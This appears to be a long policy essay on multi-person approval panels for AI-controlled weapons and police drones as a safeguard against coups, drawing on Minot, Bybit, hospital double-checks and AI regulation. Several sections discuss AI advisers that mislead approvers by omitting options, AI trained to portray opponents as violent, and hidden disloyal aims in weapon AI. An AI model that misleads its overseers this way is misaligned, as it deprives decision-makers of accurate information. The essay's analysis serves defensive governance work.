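The number of approvals required should also stay fixed when seats are empty. If a nine-member panel decided by a majority of its sitting members, a president could dismiss four of them and need three approvals instead of five, without having to find any loyal replacements.

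The president, the legislature and the supreme court could each appoint three approvers. A president who controlled only his own three seats would be in the 11% row of the table. This protection disappears if one party controls all three bodies, which is when a country would need it most. A body could also obstruct the panel by leaving its three seats empty. The rule would then become 5-of-6, and the chance of reaching enough approvers for a proper order would fall from 99.9% to about 89%.

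Opposition politicians have a strong motive to refuse an order that would help a ruler stay in power. But four of them on a 5-of-9 panel could not block an order that the other five approved, so they could restrain the ruler only through publicity. They would have a veto only if the threshold were at least six. They might then block proper orders to embarrass the government, or demand something in return for their votes. A ruler might also arrange for a compliant party to hold the opposition's seats. The regulation that protected Cox's successor gave the opposition a more limited role. The president could not have him dismissed, even for extraordinary improprieties, without first determining that there was a consensus for it among certain congressional leaders. Politicians from outside the government could similarly control the dismissal of approvers without voting on every police operation.

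Judges are used to deciding whether the state may act, and many have secure tenure. But when some people wanted the courts to appoint and supervise a new prosecutor after Cox's dismissal, Gesell called the suggestion "most unfortunate", writing that courts had to remain neutral and that prosecution and judgment had to stay separate. His objection applies more strongly to a judge who authorizes drones to act against a crowd, because the courts might later have to decide whether that action was lawful. Retired judges would avoid most of this problem, but they would no longer have secure tenure.

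Random selection makes it harder to corrupt the right people in advance. Suppose a computer draws nine approvers from a pool of 100 just before each decision, and a ruler has secretly bribed five people in the pool, enough for a majority of the panel. The chance that all five are drawn is about 1 in 600,000. But the panel will tend to share the opinions common in the pool. If 60% of the pool would accept an unlawful order, the panel will approve it about 73% of the time. Whoever vets the pool can therefore strongly influence decisions before the draw. Members might also lack the training to judge a police request, and some would be asleep or travelling. A ruler must also not be able to ask for another draw when he dislikes the answer. If 30% of the pool would accept the order, each draw gives him a 9.9% chance of approval, and seven draws would make approval more likely than not.

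These methods have different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them. Three approvers could come from the government, three from the opposition and three by lot from a pool of retired judges, with at least two approvals required from each group. A ruler who controlled all six members of two groups would have only a 2.8% chance of finding two willing members in the third, if each of them independently had a 10% chance of agreeing. Proper orders would get through about 92% of the time, less often than under a plain 5-of-9 rule but more often than with a pair of approvers. The arithmetic of 1973 is also a reason to make replacement slow, for example by not counting a new approver's vote for the first month. That would protect the panel only against a ruler who could not wait.

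### How one refusal spreads

A well-chosen panel of nine is still far smaller than the force Yoon needed in Seoul. Peter Feaver, a scholar of nuclear command, similarly told the Senate that a president who ordered a nuclear strike without an imminent threat would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow him down (The Washington Times, 2017).

An army's consent works more like a unanimity rule among the people in key positions than like a majority vote. Suppose an operation depends on 20 posts that nobody else can fill in time, and each holder obeys with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, all 20 will obey about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Under a 5-of-9 rule, nine approvers drawn from the same population would approve the order 99.9% of the time. Few real operations have 20 irreplaceable posts, and people in a chain of command influence one another, but the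 gap is so wide that the comparison probably holds even after large corrections.

Soldiers also watch what other soldiers do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models choices in which each person's costs and benefits depend on how many others have already acted. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before he will. This is unrelated to the k-of-n threshold of a panel. The paper's main example is a riot, and it lists strikes among the other applications. Refusing an order carries a similar risk for whoever goes first.

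Suppose 100 soldiers are ordered to clear a parliament. One will refuse whatever the others do, so his threshold is 0. Another will refuse once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first refusal leads to the second, those two lead to the third, and eventually all 100 refuse. If the soldier whose threshold is 1 is replaced with one whose threshold is 2, the first soldier still refuses, but nobody follows him, and the other 99 obey. The two units are almost identical, and an officer who interviewed every soldier might well see no difference.

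In general, let F(x) be the share of the unit who would refuse once a share x has done so. If r(t) is the share refusing at one moment, the share at the next is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when F(r) = r, because the refusals so far are then enough to keep the present refusers going but not to bring in anyone new. An extreme case is a unit in which everybody's number is 1. Every soldier badly wants to refuse but will do so only after one other has, so no one starts and they all obey.

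A large force is much more likely than a small group of approvers to contain someone willing to refuse first. If one person in 200 would refuse alone, the chance of finding at least one such person is about 4% among nine approvers and over 99.99% among 2,000 soldiers. Whether the refusal then spreads depends on how many others must refuse before each remaining soldier would join them, and on whether those soldiers hear about it.

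A ruler can't easily work out those numbers beforehand. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In Kuran's model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for their public position against the discomfort of hiding what they think. As long as the opposition looks weak, many who dislike the government support it in public. When the opposition seems to grow, people with milder complaints change sides, which makes it look larger still. Early in 1917, most observers believed that the Russian army was loyal to the Tsar and that no revolution could happen without the army. Three days before the Tsar's overthrow, the British ambassador reported some disorders but "nothing serious".

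Kuran also gives people different weights, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. Colonel Kim's refusal in Seoul had a large weight, and its effect did not require anyone to copy him. The other officers gave their own reasons, so the Korean case seems better evidence for many independent refusals than for a cascade.

Obedience can spread the same way refusal does. A soldier who sees his whole unit advancing may go along with something he would have refused on his own. These cascades make an army's behaviour less predictable, which deters a cautious ruler but does not reliably stop a reckless one.

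The designers of a panel can decide how much its members see of one another's votes. If all nine vote at once and in secret, no member's vote can influence another's, as the formula at the start assumes. If they vote openly and in turn, early votes may sway later ones toward either refusal or approval, and a ruler who controlled the order would have his supporters vote first.

Refusals can also affect people outside the panel. Richardson and Ruckelshaus did not stop Bork, but the dismissals helped start moves in Congress to impeach Nixon. Approvers who publicly refused to authorize an attack on a crowd might set off protests, resignations or a vote in parliament. Soldiers in a human force might also hear of the refusal and start refusing too, which robots that only check signatures would not do.

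## Whether approvers examine what they approve

A panel's protection depends on how likely each approver is to accept an unlawful order, which depends partly on whether he examines it. A second approver adds judgement if he studies the order himself, but not if he signs because a colleague has signed or because he expects a later check to catch any mistake. Investigators have compared the checks people should have made with the checks they did make in a nuclear weapons store, in hospitals and in laboratory games.

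### Six warheads at Minot

In 2007 the US Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Technicians at Minot removed the nuclear warheads, and B-52 bombers then carried the missiles south, six under each wing. On 30 August a bomber made the trip with live warheads still in the six missiles under one wing.

The mistake began when staff at Minot swapped one of the two planned pylons for another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), they changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used every day. Major General Douglas Raaberg's inquiry for the Air Force, *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, found that the munitions staff ignored their printed weekly schedule and worked from slides that a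 very junior airman prepared. Each week the operations officer and the section representatives signed the schedule's cover sheet without going through all of the schedule. The original pylon, with its warheads still in place, ended up on the schedule that the wing commander approved, so the crew that fetched it had an approved order to do so.

After that, several people should have looked at the missiles or their records.

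| Who | What the check involved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Handling team in the storage shelter | Shine a torch through a small window in every missile and read the payload label before doing anything else | The pylon left about 22 minutes after the shelter opened, though the full check takes about 45 |
| Tow driver | Confirm the payload before connecting the trailer | Raaberg found no credible evidence that he did, or that anyone told him the team had |
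| Munitions controller | Look up the pylon's status before allowing it to move | Allowed the move without looking, and said that looking was not common practice |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Confirm the payload before accepting the missiles | Did not follow the procedure |
| Loading crew | Check that each missile was in its safe setting, but not what it carried | Did this correctly |
| Bomber's navigator | Check the payload of all 12 missiles | Checked one, on the harmless pylon |

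Most of these people thought someone else had done the check. The sergeant who ran the operation in the shelter said he had given the job to two colleagues, asked one of them whether the pylon was "good to go" and was told it was. A new member of the team testified that nobody had told him to inspect anything. The driver who towed the harmless pylon skipped his check because he felt sure of what it carried.

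While the team was at the shelters, one member of the shop that prepared missiles for the flight did notice a problem. She told a colleague that this pylon had not been through her shop and was not ready. He looked at a schedule, could not find the pylon and called the team, who told him he had the wrong schedule. Another schedule and the notes on an office whiteboard matched what the team said, so he let the move go ahead. He had compared several documents that repeated the same mistake, but inspecting the pylon with a torch would have settled the question.

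The navigator's spot check was also badly chosen. Checking one missile at random would have given him an even chance of finding the warheads, and checking one on each pylon would have been certain to reveal them. A US Air Force briefing dates the discovery to between 8:37 and 8:50 that evening, more than nine hours after the bomber landed, when a crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and read the labels. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Senator Carl Levin, the chairman, said that for over 36 hours nobody had noticed the warheads were missing.

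The Defense Science Board found that crews had gradually shortened the procedure to save time, connecting the trailer before the first check was finished. Their checklists included a step to "verify" the payload, but some did not think this required looking at it. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to sign for a bomber's weapons by serial number at each handover, although it kept that rule for land-based missile warheads.

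The Minot crews had an easier question to answer than a panel of approvers would, because they could read a label to learn what was in a missile, and a panel would have no check that simple for whether a crowd is dangerous. But the crews believed they were moving harmless equipment. Approvers would know that every order involved force, so they might take more care.

### Second checks in hospitals

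Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. In an independent check, each nurse works out the right drug and dose without knowing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse shares information that may influence the other, for example by reading out the dose and asking for agreement.

Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check by a second nurse for 3,563 of these doses. In 92.5% of the required checks, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the result, and only 36 checks (1%) were independent. The odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses completed a required check than when they skipped it or left it incomplete, but the uncertainty ranged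 from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the checks may have had no benefit. Only 231 required checks were missing or incomplete, so there were few cases for comparison.

When double-checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower if nurses did it. Perhaps nurses who ask for a second opinion intend to use it. They may also be more careful in general, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

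Experiments give a somewhat better picture of double-checking. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) gave emergency and critical care nurses a simulated patient and planted errors in the medicines. ECRI, a patient safety organization, reports in *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* that 54% of single nurses and all of the pairs noticed a wrong vial, but only 9% of single nurses and 33% of pairs noticed a wrong dose.

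A randomized simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, published in March 2026, tested properly independent checks. Single nurses found 66.3% of the planted errors and pairs found 77.7%. If the second nurses had found 66.3% of the errors that the first nurses missed, the pairs would have found about 89% (1 − 0.337²). Some errors are hard for everyone to spot, which would explain part of the shortfall. Some nurses also made less effort when they knew a colleague would check after them. Nurses with under five years' experience found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, and adding the second check did not significantly improve their results. Among more experienced nurses, the second check raised the share of errors found from 63% to 83%.

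Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found too little evidence that double-checking works better than single-checking. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed why nurses skip the second check or do it less rigorously. They list interruptions, heavy workloads, having no colleague free and a belief that the risk is low. They also cite earlier findings that junior nurses hesitate to question a senior's work and that each checker may leave the responsibility to the other. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items.

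For a panel, how members check a request seems to matter more than how many of them check it. A chairman who opens a meeting by explaining why the police need their drones has primed the other members. But a panel's work differs from that of nurses, who check for accidental errors many times a shift, with a known right answer and nobody trying to fool them. Approvers would make fewer decisions and perhaps have more time for each, but they would also face requests from officials who want approval.

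### Two people and a bribe

An approver may let an order through by mistake, but may also understand it and approve it in return for something. Many organizations follow the four-eyes principle, which requires two officials to sign contracts or payments in the hope that neither will dare to be corrupt in front of the other.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the principle with a standard corruption game, in which one player can offer another money for a favour. Corruption increased when two people had to decide together. Their messages to each other suggest that this happened because the wish for profit dominated the discussion and pushed out arguments about the people the favour would hurt. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) added the second person on the side paying the bribe. This made no difference when people played once,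 but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi (2015), in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, devised a simpler test. One player rolls a die in private and reports the number. The second player hears the report, rolls another die in private and reports a number too. If the numbers match, each player receives that many euros. Otherwise, they receive nothing. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but the pairs reported a match about 82% of the time. People who made both rolls themselves reported a match about 55% of the time, so sharing the lie with a partner seems to have made lying easier. Pairs lied less when the two players' interests no longer coincided.

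A later meta-analysis, Leib, Köbis and colleagues' *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), combined experiments with nearly 11,000 participants. People lied more when their partners lied, and more as a task went on. They lied less when their lies would harm a third party. This is encouraging for a panel that decides on the use of force, provided that its members think about the people who would be harmed.

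Checking on people can also lower their opinion of the checker. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a task in which they could cheat for money and a leader who could check their reports. Participants thought leaders who checked less often were more moral, competent and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in a later game. An approver who questions every request might likewise lose the goodwill of the officials he works with and of colleagues he keeps late.

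A monitor who takes no part in the decision may be a better safeguard than a second signatory. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, in which there was substantially less bribery when a monitor could report and penalize it. The monitor did not share the decision, and the expectation of exposure deterred people. A panel could therefore include an inspector who never votes and whose career does not depend on how many orders the panel approves.

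These experiments were all games played for modest sums, with no risk of prison. They also measure greed, while a ruler's approvers may act from loyalty, fear or conviction. The experiments give reason to doubt that requiring two signatures prevents collusion, but we can't infer from them how often approvers would collude.

### Milgram's other experiments

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s bear more directly on orders to hurt someone. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man in another room stronger and stronger electric shocks, up to 450 volts, whenever he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the version researchers usually treat as the baseline, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the end.

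Two variations of Milgram's obedience experiment are relevant to panels. In the first, the volunteer sat with two actors posing as fellow volunteers. One actor refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210, and after that only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. In the second, the volunteer helped with the questions while an actor pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 continued to the final shock.

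An approver is like the volunteer who helps with the questions, because a machine carries out the order and the approver may never see the result. He might therefore agree to things he would refuse to do himself. The variation in which two people refuse suggests that one or two open objections could change a panel's vote. This is an argument against a secret ballot, which would hide the first refusal from the rest of the panel.

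The comparison with Milgram's experiments has limits. His volunteers were new to the situation and had an authority in the room pressing them to continue, whereas approvers could have training, secure posts and a lawyer to call. Later work on Milgram's records suggests that volunteers who doubted the shocks were real were more willing to continue, so his figures may be too high as an estimate of how many people would knowingly hurt someone.

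### What the signers saw at Bybit

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about 400,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which kept it in a wallet that required several people's signatures to release funds. The thieves changed what the signers saw and did not take their keys, whereas the thieves at Ronin had obtained the keys.

Bybit's signers reviewed transfers on a website that another company ran. The thieves had altered the site to show a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets. The order the signers actually approved gave the thieves control of the wallet. The signers used separate hardware devices that could have exposed the difference, but the devices displayed the order in a technical form that people could not easily interpret. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

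Every signer was authorized and, as far as anyone knows, honest. A higher threshold would not have helped if the additional signers had relied on the same website. The equivalent for a panel that controls armed machines would be a screen that shows an order to disperse rioters while the signed file permits an attack on the parliament. The signatures would be valid, so the machines would act on the file.

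A second device can decode the contents of a payment. But the reasons for using force, such as a report that people in the crowd are armed, come from outside the signed order, so even a perfect display of the order could not show whether they are true.

### Eighty-six seconds

Armed forces already use AI to describe the situation to the people who approve attacks. A War on the Rocks article reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's Claude model, helped generate and rank targets during the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. By the article's calculation, a widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision.

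That figure assumes one person decides on every strike in turn. Ten teams that divided the list between them would have more than 14 minutes for each strike. A panel can't divide its work so easily, because several people must examine each order. Under a 5-of-9 rule, 1,000 strikes a day need 5,000 examinations. At ten minutes each, that is about 833 hours of work a day, or over 100 approvers on eight-hour shifts. Nine people trying to keep up would have to approve most orders almost unread.

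In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the time, the information or the ability to challenge the system's recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, as Military Times reported. Another witness, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, warned that it can become hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

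The hearing also covered a decision not to shoot. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An approver who had only an accurate summary, such as "two men firing a machine gun from a vehicle", would probably have agreed to shoot.

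It is still unclear how much AI contributes to mistaken strikes. On the first day of the Iran war, a cruise missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. American military investigators said US forces had probably fired it. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by the time of the hearing. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned against blaming AI for every problem, since it can also help verify intelligence and people set the rules it works under.

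### One adviser for the whole panel

Suppose nine approvers in nine cities receive a request to use police drones against a crowd. None of them can watch hours of video from 40 cameras, so an AI system summarizes it and reports that several people are carrying weapons and that officers are in danger. The approvers do not confer, and each spends ten minutes considering the summary. If the system has mistaken umbrellas for rifles, all nine will be relying on the same false report, which is an example of a common-cause failure.

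An AI adviser could do this without making a false statement. A *War on the Rocks* article describes a "triage trap", in which the system decides which options a commander sees. In the example, the adviser might leave out that many people in the crowd are members of parliament, or omit the option of waiting. The approvers could question everything in the summary and still not know what was missing. The article also warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a sophisticated system, and expects it to grow as AI becomes more capable. That seems plausible, because an approver who has found the adviser right 500 times has some reason to trust it the next time.

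The danger is greater if the government that wants the approvals also supplies the system that advises the approvers. It could instruct or train the system to describe its opponents as violent, and honest approvers who relied on it would approve the requests without the government having to bribe or replace any of them. The same system might also draft the request, suggest the legal justification and answer the approvers' questions, so an approver who asked for a second opinion would get it from the same source.

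Human staff have misled decision-makers in similar ways for centuries, but they could disagree with one another or speak to a journalist. Many copies of one model would probably share the same blind spots. *War on the Rocks* proposes that a second AI system challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before the decision is made. This might well help, though the article reports no trial of it. The second system would need different training, different data and a different supplier, or it could repeat the first one's mistake.

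### Making approvers look

Independent displays are the most direct answer to the Bybit theft. Each approver would have a device, made by a different supplier from the main system, that shows in plain words what the signed order would allow the machines to do. He would approve the order only if the display matched the description he had been considering. The evidence for this comes from incidents, not trials. At Barksdale, a crew that read the labels found in minutes what the paperwork had concealed for a day and a half. The nearest equivalent for checking the facts behind an order would be raw video, or a telephone line to an officer at the scene whom the approver chooses himself.

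Separate briefings have better support, though most of it comes from studies of nurses. Approvers could receive the evidence individually and record a provisional answer before learning what the others think. They could also have different tasks, with one studying the video and another the legal basis. In the 2026 simulation, only experienced people gained from an independent check, which suggests choosing experienced approvers. The procedure should also allow for delay, which averaged about five minutes for each set of medicines in the simulation. If the provisional answers became visible once everyone had recorded one, a first refusal could influence the others without the chairman being able to prime them.

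Requiring written reasons would make it harder to approve an order without reading it. In one hospital simulation that ECRI cites, nurses with a general checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, while those whose checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity caught 80%. A form could likewise require approvers to state who is in the crowd, who has seen a weapon and what will happen if the police wait an hour. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments in which people had to justify their judgements. It concludes that people think more carefully if they know beforehand that they will have to do so and do not know what their audience wants to hear. If they do know, they tend to say what the audience wants. Approvers should therefore write for a court or an inspector, because they would know what the ruler wanted. Written reasons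 lose their value if an AI system drafts them.

Test cases could counter the boredom of approving one proper order after another. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for particular objects in images like those from an airport baggage scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports already insert fictional weapons into their scanners' images to keep staff alert. A panel could be sent fictional unlawful orders in the same way, each with a marking that the approvers could not see but that would make the machines reject the order.

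Tests would also give some idea of how likely each approver is to accept an unlawful order. If an approver refused 29 test orders in a row, an auditor could be 95% confident that he would accept fewer than 10% of similar orders, because someone who accepted 10% would have less than a 5% chance of refusing all 29 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). However, a ruler's real order might be more persuasive than any test order. A ruler who saw the results would also learn which arguments worked, so somebody outside the government would have to run the tests and keep the records. Failing a test must also have consequences. A sergeant in the Minot handling team failed an unannounced test of the same missile check on 25 June 2007 and was still doing the job two months later.

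The last remedy is to limit how many orders a panel may consider in a day. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping double-checks for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them. In their review, reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems all improved compliance, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent, and staff can comply more often without thinking more carefully. An approver who needs half an hour for each order can handle 16 in an eight-hour day. That might be enough for a police force that rarely uses armed drones, but not for an army that wanted 1,000 strikes a day, whose commanders would soon ask the panel to approve whole classes of target in advance.

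## Requiring many people to authorize AI soldiers and police

Governments already review and approve each new type of armed machine before it enters service, and commanders then decide when to use it. Rules that require several people to agree on a particular case are rarer. One of the few in AI law applies to identifying people and does not cover using force against them.

### Two people to confirm a face

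Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act bars users of remote biometric identification systems from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. *Recital 17* defines these systems as AI that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. One example is a camera that picks wanted people out of a crowd. The two-person requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

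That exception covers the agencies most likely to detain somebody because of a match. The rule is also fairly easy to satisfy. Under the act's explanatory notes, both people may work for the same organization and one may be the system's operator, so two officers in the same office could meet the requirement. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed the duties for this kind of system to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

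The act is stricter when police identify people in public places in real time. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*, a law firm's copy of one of the act's notes, a court or an independent authority should authorize each use, and its decision binds the police. They may start without permission only when the situation is too urgent to get it first. They must then request it within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the data.

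This is closer to a panel for armed police drones, since the decision-maker is outside the police and rules case by case. The emergency arrangement would work badly for such drones, though. Deleting the data undoes part of the harm from an unlawful face search, but a shooting has no comparable remedy, and a coup might be over in less than 24 hours. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

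### Three signatures at the Pentagon

The main American rule on armed machines is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development begins. The same officials must approve it again before it enters service, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

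They have to confirm, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator for more instructions.

A substantial change to the weapon's software, missions, surroundings or targets requires new approvals. So if the Pentagon had approved a drone for attacking tanks abroad, using it against a crowd in Washington would presumably need another review. But the three officials approve a weapon and its intended uses, and the directive doesn't require several people to agree before each attack.

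The three signatures are also a limited safeguard because all the officials work under the same president. If there is an urgent military need, any one of them can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the whole review, and then only the deputy secretary has to sign. The directive applies only to the Department of Defense, so it does not cover city police or the border patrol.

Several kinds of weapon need no senior review. Weapons that shoot down incoming missiles or drones to protect a base, ship or vehicle are exempt if an operator supervises them and can intervene. So are semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. An AI system that ranks targets for an operator to accept would seem to qualify for the second exemption, even if the operator accepts a target every 90 seconds.

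In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon determines which systems need the three signatures. CSIS wants the definition to include the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons, while Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update.

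Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against a hurried rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement.

### Bills in Congress and pressure for speed

A directive is a weak way to check the executive, because the executive can withdraw it. Forethought made this point in its 2026 policy article and suggested putting rules into the annual defence and intelligence bills, because Congress has to pass those.

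Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. It largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its text. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

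One operator could meet all of these conditions, so the Senate text would ensure human control without requiring more than one person. It would protect soldiers and civilians from machines that malfunction, but do much less to stop a president from using working machines to break the law. Other Democrats' bills include Kirsten Gillibrand's, which would ban the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, and one by Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam, which supplied parts of the committee's text. Liang notes that the committee's text was less specific about protection from domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. The House version mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own policy.

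Negotiators were still working on a joint text in late 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

The administration of the United States, NATO's largest military power, has been moving the other way. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of it. When Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. NSPM-11 told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of the previous administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's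 National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up drones and robots across the armed forces. It is supposed to start operating by 1 October 2027, and the team setting it up wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers to it if Congress did not legislate (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

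The Pentagon's softer rules have had mixed success. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, surveyed officials running ten military AI projects about six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2021. Most had at least begun to follow them. But four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, officials could easily neglect a panel that depended on such guidance.

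### Separate commands or joint approval

In their report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from the principle that no one person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. They suggest two ways to achieve this, both as directions to explore rather than finished designs.

One approach is to divide the weapons among many officers. The army would keep its existing chain of command, and each junior officer would be in charge of a small group of machines. A general who wanted a large force would need many of these officers to cooperate, as he does now with human troops.

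The other is to let a large group of machines act together but require several people to approve its orders before they take effect. The number of approvers could rise with the importance of the decision, so a larger change in the force's strategic objectives would need more of them. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders.

Dividing command of the weapons among many officers preserves more of the protection that enforcers' consent used to provide than requiring many people to approve their use. Suppose a country has 10,000 armed drones and 500 officers who each command 20 of them. A coup that needs 2,000 drones then needs at least 100 officers. If each officer would join with probability 0.1, independently of the others, a plotter can expect about 50 recruits and has almost no chance of finding 100. He also has to approach people who might report him. Officers who refuse still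 have their own drones and could use them to defend the parliament, which an approver with only a vote could not do.

The protection depends on how much force one officer may command relative to how much a coup needs. If each officer had 500 drones, there would be 20 officers, and a plotter would need four of them to join. With the same 0.1 probability of each officer joining, he would find at least four about 13% of the time. If officers were more willing to join, even dividing the drones into small groups would give little protection. At a probability of 0.3, about 150 of the 500 officers would join, which is more than enough.

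However, hundreds of drones that share information and react as one unit are probably more effective than the same drones in separate groups that wait for their officers. Joint approval keeps the large unit intact, but it relies on a handful of approvers who may be far from the scene. These approvers should be able to accept or refuse other people's requests and to halt an operation, but not to start one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn elsewhere in their report that if powerful AI systems deferred completely to a committee that interpreted their rules, the committee itself could stage a coup. Approvers who could both draft and sign an order would pose the same danger.

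An army could combine the two methods. A panel would approve the aim, place and duration of an operation, and many officers would each direct a few machines within those limits. A ruler would then need both a compliant panel and enough compliant officers.

Requiring the court's approval before an order takes effect, as in the European rule on live face recognition, would protect the parliament even when the judges are asleep, cut off or slow to decide. If orders took effect unless the court blocked them, a plotter would benefit from those delays. Judge Gesell took 25 days to rule on Cox's dismissal, so a court that supervised drones would need judges on duty at all hours and a quick procedure.

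Davidson and colleagues also want weapons to have an off-switch that people can operate remotely. The switch should be a simple, fixed mechanism that does not depend on the AI behaving as its trainers hoped, so that it still works if somebody has hidden a disloyal aim in the AI. But a president with sole control of the switch could shut down the drones of every officer who opposed him. One answer is to give each group's officers a switch for their own machines and require several people to approve shutting down the whole force.

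They propose other limits that would reduce what a panel has to decide. A country might bar fully autonomous weapons from firing on its own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising. Several independent companies should supply the weapons and the AI in them, so that one disloyal supplier could not subvert the whole force. The same rules should cover general-purpose robots if someone could quickly turn them into soldiers.

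Forethought's 2026 article discusses both main ideas as possible legislation and adds geofencing, or building a machine so that it works only in certain places. An army's drones might be unable to arm inside the country's borders without extra approvals. This would hardly hinder the army in a foreign war. It can't restrain police machines in the same way, since police work at home, but stricter limits could apply around the parliament, the courts and the broadcasters.

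### Permission that runs out

The idea of sharing control over a running AI system is older than these proposals. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger called for research on, among other problems, ways for several parties to jointly control whether a powerful AI system runs. Their paper was a research agenda and did not offer a design for weapons.

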